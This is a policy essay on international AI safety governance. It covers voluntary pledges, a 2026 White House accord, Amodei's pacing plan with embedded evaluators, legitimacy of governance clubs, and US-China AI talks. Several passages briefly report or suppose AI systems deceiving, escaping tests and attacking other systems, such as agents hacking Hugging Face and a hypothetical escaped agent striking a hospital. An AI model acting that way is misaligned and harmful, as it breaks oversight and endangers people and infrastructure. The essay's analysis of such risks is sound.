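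By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the pledge's 20 signatories had published a safety policy, according to METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. None of the Chinese signatories had done so. Publishing a policy is the easiest part of the pledge to keep, and it is weak evidence that a company would follow the policy if a valuable model failed the test.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about their safety work. These commitments overlap a good deal with the Seoul text, but they do not require a company to name an intolerable risk or to stop when it reaches one. The alliance works under a research institute of China's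 industry ministry, so the state could press members to comply.

The Future of Life Institute grades American and Chinese AI developers on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest with a C+, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) got no better than a D. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and a Western group sets the criteria, which probably puts Chinese companies at some disadvantage. But Meta and xAI, both American, scored about as badly.

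### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord of 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four undertakings. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and to ensure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is also to assess them. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and see that any problems are fixed.

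*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord says only that turning its steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. It does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

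The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on outside checks and board oversight, but weaker on restraint. A company could find a dangerous capability, report it to the board committee and continue training while it looked for a remedy, because none of the four undertakings requires it to stop.

In *AI #188*, the blogger thezvi reads the accord as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. Trump's signature probably makes a federal lawsuit over such meetings less likely, but it does not change the Sherman Act, under which a customer or a smaller competitor could still sue.

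Voluntary promises can gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publishes a safety pledge it never meant to keep. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The threat of enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote one framework for the California law alongside its own policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

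### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

The accord followed unusual appeals from inside the industry. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). By September Amodei had concluded that developers also needed to slow down.

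In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has begun to help build its successors (recursive self-improvement), which could make it advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could, within six to 12 months, take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The attack did happen, but this forecast comes from someone with an interest in the policy.

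Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training.

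His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
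3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

China enters only at the third step. The second step is open only to companies in democratic countries, so DeepSeek could not join even if it accepted every rule. Amodei says the steps need not be taken strictly in order, so talks with Beijing could begin early.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the United States and China might start with a limited agreement to ban AI assistance for biological weapons and require tests of powerful models before release. A later agreement could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify. Meanwhile, he wants tighter controls on chips, model theft and distillation, in the hope that a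 wider American lead over the next three to five years will make Beijing more willing to negotiate.

### Rivals, presidents and Beijing respond

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Elon Musk, owner of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Of the three, only Altman made a promise, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

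Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse but not against the danger that worries Amodei most, since a model can help build its successor or escape from a test without being released.

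Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Others on the American right suspected Anthropic of a commercial motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from start-ups. This argument has some force because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover few start-ups, because they would apply only to developers that use very large amounts of computing power and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

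On 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, as quoted in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global rule-making. Beijing had little reason to treat his essay as a neutral safety proposal, since its second step does exclude Chinese companies and he openly wants to slow China down. Anthropic had also barred users in China, and companies anywhere that are majority-owned from China, as Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on its behalf.

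Madeline Carr, who studies the international politics of technology at University College London, criticised the plan for overlooking China's existing rules, such as the requirement that developers register public chatbots with a regulator. The plan treats China as a country to bring under control later, although China regulated generative AI in 2023, well before the US had any comparable law.

Amodei's best answer is that a Chinese rule cannot reassure the United States unless someone outside China can check that developers obey it, and that a rule for public chatbots may not cover a model that a developer or an army keeps to itself. His case also depends on democracies leading in AI. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that they must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules, and that they can do so because they have more computing power. Bauschard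 (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and leaves unclear what leading in AI would mean.

The point about verification is the stronger of the two, but it applies equally to American companies. Chinese officials cannot see what happens inside OpenAI, and evaluators that OpenAI selects are unlikely to reassure them.

### Who employs the evaluators?

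The embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that has progressed furthest. Amodei promised them desks, badges and company laptops, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* argues that the comparison is misleading, because a bank examiner works for the regulator, while an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they write. The column also reports a complaint from David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

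Even a fully independent evaluator can only report its findings. Karpf (2026) notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because they are backed by serious government penalties.

Older industries suggest that companies' own safety rules work better when breaking them carries penalties. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American reactor operators founded an institute to inspect and grade one another's plants. The institute is widely credited with making the plants safer, but insurers used its grades and a federal regulator could shut a plant down. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme originally had no such penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies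 did.

Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November 2026, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). thezvi credits the companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. If American developers hesitate to show their secrets to friendly American evaluators, they will be even slower to accept inspectors from a joint US-China body.

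### What happens when a rival does not follow?

Anthropic's record is the best evidence on whether one company can keep a promise to stop. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough by standards set in advance. The policy led the company to put stronger protections around a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The protections required money and effort, but the model still went on sale.

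In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Under its new policy, it would hold back a model for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world's most capable model may end up less safe than before. But if every developer agreed to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one would ever pause, and none would in a close race, which is the most dangerous situation in models of AI races.

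OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 is similar to Anthropic's. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each policy can be sensible on its own, but together they let the least careful frontier company set the standard for the rest.

Companies still hold back for short periods without waiting for a rival to do the same, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. OpenAI withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because of alignment problems. In a November post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

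Chinese models trail American ones by six or seven months, so a six-week delay, about a fifth of that lead, would not let China catch up. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is longer than the whole lead. That could work only if Chinese developers slowed down too, whether by agreement, for lack of chips, or because they had fewer American advances to learn from. The participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* saw Zhipu and Moonshot still pressing ahead.

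The columnist in The New Indian Express thinks Amodei is wrong to rely on chip controls. He thinks the essay fits a case described by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader is cautious and the laggard is racing. In that case, a greater fear of catastrophe would stop the laggard, but a shortage of chips would not. He therefore expects more from sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing, an idea he says the essay covers in one sentence. Chip controls could still make it harder for the laggard to overtake the leader, but they also give China another reason to distrust the proposal.

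Domestic rivals are closer than foreign ones and matter more from month to month. A six-week delay might let OpenAI overtake Anthropic, even if neither had anything to fear from DeepSeek. A pact between the two American companies would solve this problem if they could lawfully make one, but they would first need a way to measure the pace of development. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on ModelTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. In November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after their initial training and suggested that the industry use these to track its speed. Such a measure would miss whatever a model learns later, when developers train it to carry out tasks, and companies could shift their effort to that stage.

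Amodei no longer expects companies to set safety rules by themselves. In his second essay, he asks Congress to require risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Such a law would bind Meta and xAI as well as Anthropic, and would spare them the antitrust problem of agreeing on rules among themselves. It would not cover the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models Americans could still download.

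## Why should countries outside a club accept its rules?

An American safety law cannot bind Chinese developers unless Beijing cooperates, and even a pact between Washington and Beijing would affect 191 other members of the United Nations. A club can press outsiders to comply by withholding chips or market access. But a government that complies only to avoid a penalty will stop when the penalty weakens or when it finds another supplier. It may follow a rule longer if it thinks the club had a right to impose it.

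### The right to make rules

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, sets out the best-known standard for judging international bodies. It distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. A club might have one kind of legitimacy without the other, for example if it is well run but unpopular, or if it keeps undeserved trust by hiding its failures.

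In their account, an institution with the right to rule is justified in making rules and penalizing violations. Others have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on whether they like a particular rule. Members of a club have such a reason because they agreed to follow its rules, but outsiders didn't, so their reason must come from something other than agreement.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an international institution legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a "legitimacy veto". Consent from democracies counts for more, but a poor democracy has little practical choice about joining the World Trade Organization, so its consent is not really voluntary. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.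 A world democracy cannot solve the problem either, because there is no global electorate or parliament.

They propose a mixed standard instead. Under it, a legitimate institution has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. It does not persist in serious injustice, it provides benefits that no feasible alternative could provide much better, and it broadly does what it claims to do. It also gives outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its aims. These are presumptions rather than strict requirements, and an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them.

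Political scientists often sort claims to legitimacy by whether they rest on participation, fair procedure or results. Buchanan and Keohane's standard includes consent (participation), honesty and openness (procedure), and benefits and the avoidance of injustice (results). A club without a major power starts out weaker on participation, so its claim to legitimacy depends more on procedure and results.

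Under Buchanan and Keohane's consent condition, China's absence would not count against an AI club, because China is not a democracy. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a test that gives its consent less weight than a democracy's. That is a problem on Buchanan and Keohane's own terms, because they want a standard that people with different moral views can share. Governments of all kinds are more likely to agree on the conditions about benefits, honesty and openness.

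The justification a club needs also depends on whether it is trying to govern outsiders. The G7's code of conduct requires nothing of Laos. A ban on imports from countries without approved AI rules would put economic pressure on Laos to change what it does, and would need a much better justification.

### Applying the standard to Pax Silica

Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is a useful test because it could affect outsiders considerably. Sean Tseng of The Epoch Times reported that the signatories want to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors", who could use it to gain a military advantage or undue economic leverage over them. They also stress working together to enforce their respective rules against "undue access, influence, or control".

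Most signatories are democracies, although Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not, and several European democracies hesitated to join. The countries most likely to lose access had no part in the decision. Outsiders would be somewhat safer if the group stopped criminals from stealing powerful models, but a secure supply of chips mainly benefits members.

The group's honesty is harder to judge. When the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA. On the day of the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies headquartered in China and certain other countries from using advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere. The rule is American policy rather than the coalition's, so it does not break the State Department's assurance, but it gives Beijing a reason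 to doubt that assurance. The signatories published their text, but its reported terms include no way for a country or company to contest being treated as hostile.

### Applying it to the White House accord

Bernstein (2015), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, notes that scholars have raised legitimacy concerns about private and mixed public-private systems as well as international organisations. The September 2026 accord between President Trump and six American technology companies is a mixed system.

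American voters elected the president who signed the accord but not the heads of the companies, and people in other countries elected none of them. Its results might still justify the accord if nothing much better is feasible. A binding law of the kind Amodei wants would probably do more for safety. But the president opposes slowing down, so the accord may be the most anyone can get for now.

The accord does worst on procedure. Companies have been uneven in showing that they kept earlier pledges, and under this accord they report to a committee of their own board rather than to the public. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer can fairly assume that something is wrong. The accord's outside auditors could provide a similar inspection, but each company can choose its own auditors.

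Accountability is not enough either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors rather than to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, AI companies answer to shareholders, and Pax Silica's officials to its member governments.

### Who has been left out?

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined. This finding is the usual evidence of exclusion.

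Its sample consisted of the OECD and G20 AI principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration, and the ministers' statement from the Seoul summit.

| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
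| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

Only the G7 members were party to all seven initiatives in the sample. No other country could have been, because one of the seven was a statement that only G7 members could make. China was party to just two, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration.

The larger figure also depends on the choice of sample. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence left out regional agreements, the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by the UN's cultural and scientific agency, UNESCO, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. All UN members could vote on the resolutions, so if the body had counted them, hardly any country would have been left out entirely. The body was also recommending new UN institutions, which gave it a reason to emphasise the gap. Even so, the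 regional differences are too large for the sample alone to explain. The body's slides also ranked nine of the missing countries among the top 60 AI nations, so not all of them were minor in AI.

The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still used the figure of 118 a year later, although that number was already going out of date. In September 2024 world leaders had adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to the scientific panel and the dialogue on AI that the General Assembly has since created. Almost 90 countries and organisations backed the New Delhi declaration. China founded another organisation, WAICO, in 2026, and its signatories include Laos, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo, which were almost certainly among the 118.

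Every UN member can now take part in at least one forum on AI, the UN dialogue, but it cannot make rules. Much smaller groups, or the United States alone, still decide who can buy advanced chips or use the best models.

The advisory body argues that wider membership would be fairer, because people should have a meaningful role in decisions about technology that affects them. It also argues that wider membership would make the rules more effective, because gaps in them encourage countries to compete by lowering their standards and make it harder to respond to incidents that cross borders.

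These arguments call for different members. Togo has no frontier developer, so its absence barely weakens rules on training. But an escaped AI agent could attack a hospital in Togo, and its government would deserve a say out of fairness even if safety did not require one. A United Nations press release on the report made this point about AI companies, warning that most people may have to bear the effects of AI "without their having any say". The people of Togo therefore have a complaint against those companies even if no club ever makes a rule for them.

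### China and "exclusive groupings"

On 16 November 2026, the day after the San Francisco signing, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the declaration. She called AI a shared asset of humanity and said "there should be no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", as Tseng quotes her. She wanted all parties to develop and govern AI together. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, was harsher, accusing the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

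The complaint about ideology fits this group poorly, since two of its members are Gulf monarchies. It applies more fairly to the Seoul Declaration's promise to promote democratic values, or to Amodei's plan for companies in democracies to agree on rules before approaching China. The complaint about exclusion is stronger, because Beijing can reasonably suspect it is one of the "hostile actors" the San Francisco signatories mean, even though they did not name China.

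China's alternative, set out in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, calls for open and fair institutions and for standards based on broad consensus. It also asks anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. In June 2026 Mao said that AI should not belong to major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that President Xi called for a global effort the following month and objected to the "overstretching" of national security. Lim sums up China's aim as an equal seat where countries set AI standards.

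### Does China meet its own standard?

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is open to every country. But only about a fifth of the UN's members have signed on, which is short of a broad consensus. India has stayed out, and *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, attributes this to lasting distrust between India and China.

WAICO's openness does not make it neutral, since China hosts it and is by far its strongest member in AI. Until the organisation is fully running, nobody can tell whether its smaller members could defeat a Chinese proposal or hold Chinese developers accountable for an accident.

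Some critics say China is using its AI conference to win over the global South and gain dominance, a charge that a reporter from the state broadcaster raised in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). The charge may well be true, but it would not settle whether WAICO is legitimate. The United States also hopes to gain customers and influence from its coalition. Buchanan and Keohane's standard concerns what an institution does, and a self-interested founder can still create one that serves other countries.

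China's conduct outside WAICO is harder to reconcile with its principles. Its 2025 rare-earth restrictions limited other countries' supplies, though it could reply that the United States restricted exports first. Chinese open-weight models give poorer countries cheap access to AI, but if one proved dangerous, those countries would bear the risk without having agreed to its release.

Mao Ning praised an exclusive meeting at the same briefing where she criticised exclusive groupings. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026) records her calling the coming summit of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents groundbreaking and saying that the three countries shouldered important responsibilities. China could answer that the summit was about relations between the three and denied technology to nobody. That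 defence is fair, but it would apply equally to the G7's code of conduct. If China accepts that reasoning, it should object to clubs that disadvantage outsiders, not to small groups as such.

### The objection to a duopoly

India, which belongs to neither camp, has consistently argued that governance must not become a way of freezing the gap in AI capability, according to The Tribune. If the United States and China agreed that nobody could train a model more powerful than today's best, they would give up future progress, but other countries would lose the chance to catch up. India has objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

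The Tribune's columnist therefore takes little comfort from direct talks between the two major AI powers, the United States and China. The 20 countries that called for control in September want institutions that many states take part in, while the United States and China have set up a dialogue only for themselves. The dialogue began with the risk of conflict between the two, but the columnist fears that it could become an effort to set rules for everyone.

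Including both the United States and China would give a framework good coverage, but the other 191 countries might still have no reason to accept it. How much reason they have to object depends on what the two governments do. If one warns the other about an escaped AI agent, other countries are safer and have no new rules to follow. If the two agree on which capabilities are dangerous and refuse chips to any country whose developers exceed that limit, they are making rules for every other country.

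The columnist wants India to help define terms such as "incident" and "capability threshold" before that happens, while they are still open. India has some leverage because the United States and China compete for its market, and that competition also makes it harder for them to collude. But India has not used every opportunity to take part, since it joined Pax Silica but did not sign the September call. It has little ground to complain of having no voice in a body it chose not to join, but it was not given the choice to join the dialogue between Washington and Beijing.

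### In defence of starting small

Defenders of clubs reply that small groups act faster. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create a UN scientific panel on AI, and the panel's first thematic brief appeared two years later. The G7 produced its code of conduct for developers within a few months in 2023. A two-year delay can make a rule useless when new models appear every few weeks.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two of their conditions if no feasible alternative exists, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. A club formed after a serious AI accident might qualify, but it would stop qualifying if it kept citing the emergency for years while refusing to let anyone else in.

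Letting countries join later can make up for excluding them at the start, as it did when China joined the ozone agreement and the Financial Action Task Force. Much depends on how newcomers qualify. The certification plan of Trager and colleagues would apply the same safety standards to every applicant, whereas the G7's "trusted partners" scheme would have let the US government choose who qualified. Newcomers also need some power to change the rules, because otherwise they would be accepting terms that other countries wrote to suit themselves.

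Universal bodies also have faults. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN Commission on Human Rights, which lost credibility because its members included governments notorious for abuses. Libya chaired it in 2003. If a body requires unanimity, a single state can block it. Majority voting avoids this, as when the General Assembly appointed its AI panel over American opposition, but that panel only gives advice. If a majority tried to impose a limit on American developers, the United States would probably ignore it.

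Weak states may also do better in an unequal institution than in none. Buchanan and Keohane argue that such states generally have less to fear from powerful countries that dominate an institution than from powerful countries acting outside one. By that reasoning, a US-China agreement that developing countries could criticise and influence would be better than a race they could not influence, but this would not be a reason to accept whatever terms the two powers offered.

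Some outsiders may eventually accept a club because it works. This will be hard to show for AI safety, because success means that no disaster happens, and a careless but lucky club would have the same record as a careful one. Buchanan and Keohane suggest judging an institution partly by its openness, since outsiders can more easily see whether it answers questions than whether it is effective. They admit that openness has drawbacks, such as encouraging negotiators to take tough positions in public, but think secrecy should require a good reason.

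An AI club could publish its testing methods, incident reports and reasons for rejecting applicants, while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon. A laboratory in Nairobi or Shanghai could then check the club's claim that a model was dangerous, even if the laboratory's government was not a member.

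## What did the official US-China AI talks of 2023 and 2024 produce?

The United States and China can also deal with each other directly. Between November 2023 and November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met twice and discussed AI both times. Their officials also met for a day in Geneva to discuss AI, and each country backed the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. Both governments reported agreeing on only one specific point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

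The public record of these talks is mostly readouts. The two governments issued no joint text on AI in this period, so each chose what to report, and their choices differed in much the same way from meeting to meeting.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed that their governments should hold talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety.

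The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also reports an agreement to hold government talks on AI, but does not mention risk or safety. It lists the talks next to a working group on illegal drugs, as examples of "dialogue and cooperation". Elsewhere it groups AI with climate change as a field where the two countries have common interests. China had agreed to discuss AI more broadly, including who could have the technology, while the United States had agreed to discuss its dangers.

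Xi told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and asked him to lift the sanctions. A month earlier, the Biden administration had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. According to the American account, Biden replied that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used to undermine its own security. Neither government linked this dispute to the planned AI talks, but it came up again as soon as the talks began.

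The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the result on AI a "modest deliverable" because the presidents had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. The two governments took six months to settle these questions and, according to the South China Morning Post, discussed the agenda several times.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments still announced different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gave the topic as AI risk and safety. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to include export controls.

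American officials had already ruled out bargaining over those controls. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) quoted them as saying that their "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and reported that they did not want joint research either. They wanted each side to explain how it saw the technical risks. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reported that this would include how each country defined "risk" and "safety".

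The delegations met on 14 May at a Geneva hotel. They talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation, which included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Chhabra was the National Security Council's senior director for technology and later joined Anthropic. Center was the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology.

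Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter's translation of the Chinese readout. The delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, although The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

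The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued the day after the meeting, with the Chinese government's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the other side | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
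| International rules | More consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the UN as the main channel |
| What comes next | Open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House did not specify the misuse it was complaining about. The Chinese complaint was much clearer, but it concerned the policy that the Americans had refused to negotiate.

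The Americans had said beforehand that they did not want a joint statement, so the lack of one was not a sign that the talks had gone badly. One official told reporters that the United States was competing with China "to shape the rules of the road", while exploring whether every country could accept some of the same rules. He contrasted the talks with Washington's closer work with "like-minded partners". To agree on a joint text, the two sides might also have had to settle whether the UN should take the lead, as China wanted.

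The failure to hold a second round is more telling. Neither readout gave a date for one. In August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, the Chinese government announced that the two sides would hold a second round at an appropriate time. They had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend them (RSIS 2024). In September 2026 Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that the two countries had held no formal dialogue on AI in the previous two years.

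### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping countries build their capacity in AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

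The American resolution encourages governments to develop safeguards for AI and calls on them not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution calls on richer countries to help poorer ones with technology and training. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, language Beijing can cite against American export controls.

Neither text commits a government to much, because both are General Assembly recommendations and leave out military AI. A country that supported them would not have to test models before release, allow laboratory inspections or sell chips. The United States could therefore endorse non-discrimination and keep its export controls, while China could endorse trustworthy AI without accepting an American definition of it.

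The wording still mattered to both sides. An American official told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the March text. The resolutions show that the two governments could accept each other's language on civilian AI, at least when doing so committed them to nothing.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, 11 days after Trump's election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same sentence, but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

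The sentence concerns AI because both governments put it in their paragraph on AI, though neither version contains the words "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the meaning explicit by reporting that humans, "instead of AI", should keep control.

The two versions differ again in the rest of the paragraph. In the American version, the presidents also agreed on the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese ministry's English text omits both points and reports only that the presidents wanted more international cooperation and AI that benefits everyone. Xi may well have agreed to the American points at the meeting, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise it hasn't published. The sentence on nuclear weapons is therefore the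 only specific commitment that both governments clearly made.

The agreement took a year of diplomacy. When asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reported that the Chinese had resisted for months.

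The United States, Britain and France had already declared in 2022 that humans would stay in control of their nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American arms control official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. In July, China suspended its separate nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which had similar wording on human control of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed since September, he said that only Beijing could explain its decision.

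### What the nuclear sentence does not cover

The presidents agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on how AI may influence that decision. An AI system could analyse satellite images, conclude that missiles were on their way and recommend a response. If a president had ten minutes to decide and followed the recommendation, a human would have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires, but would have relied on the system both to assess the threat and to choose the response.

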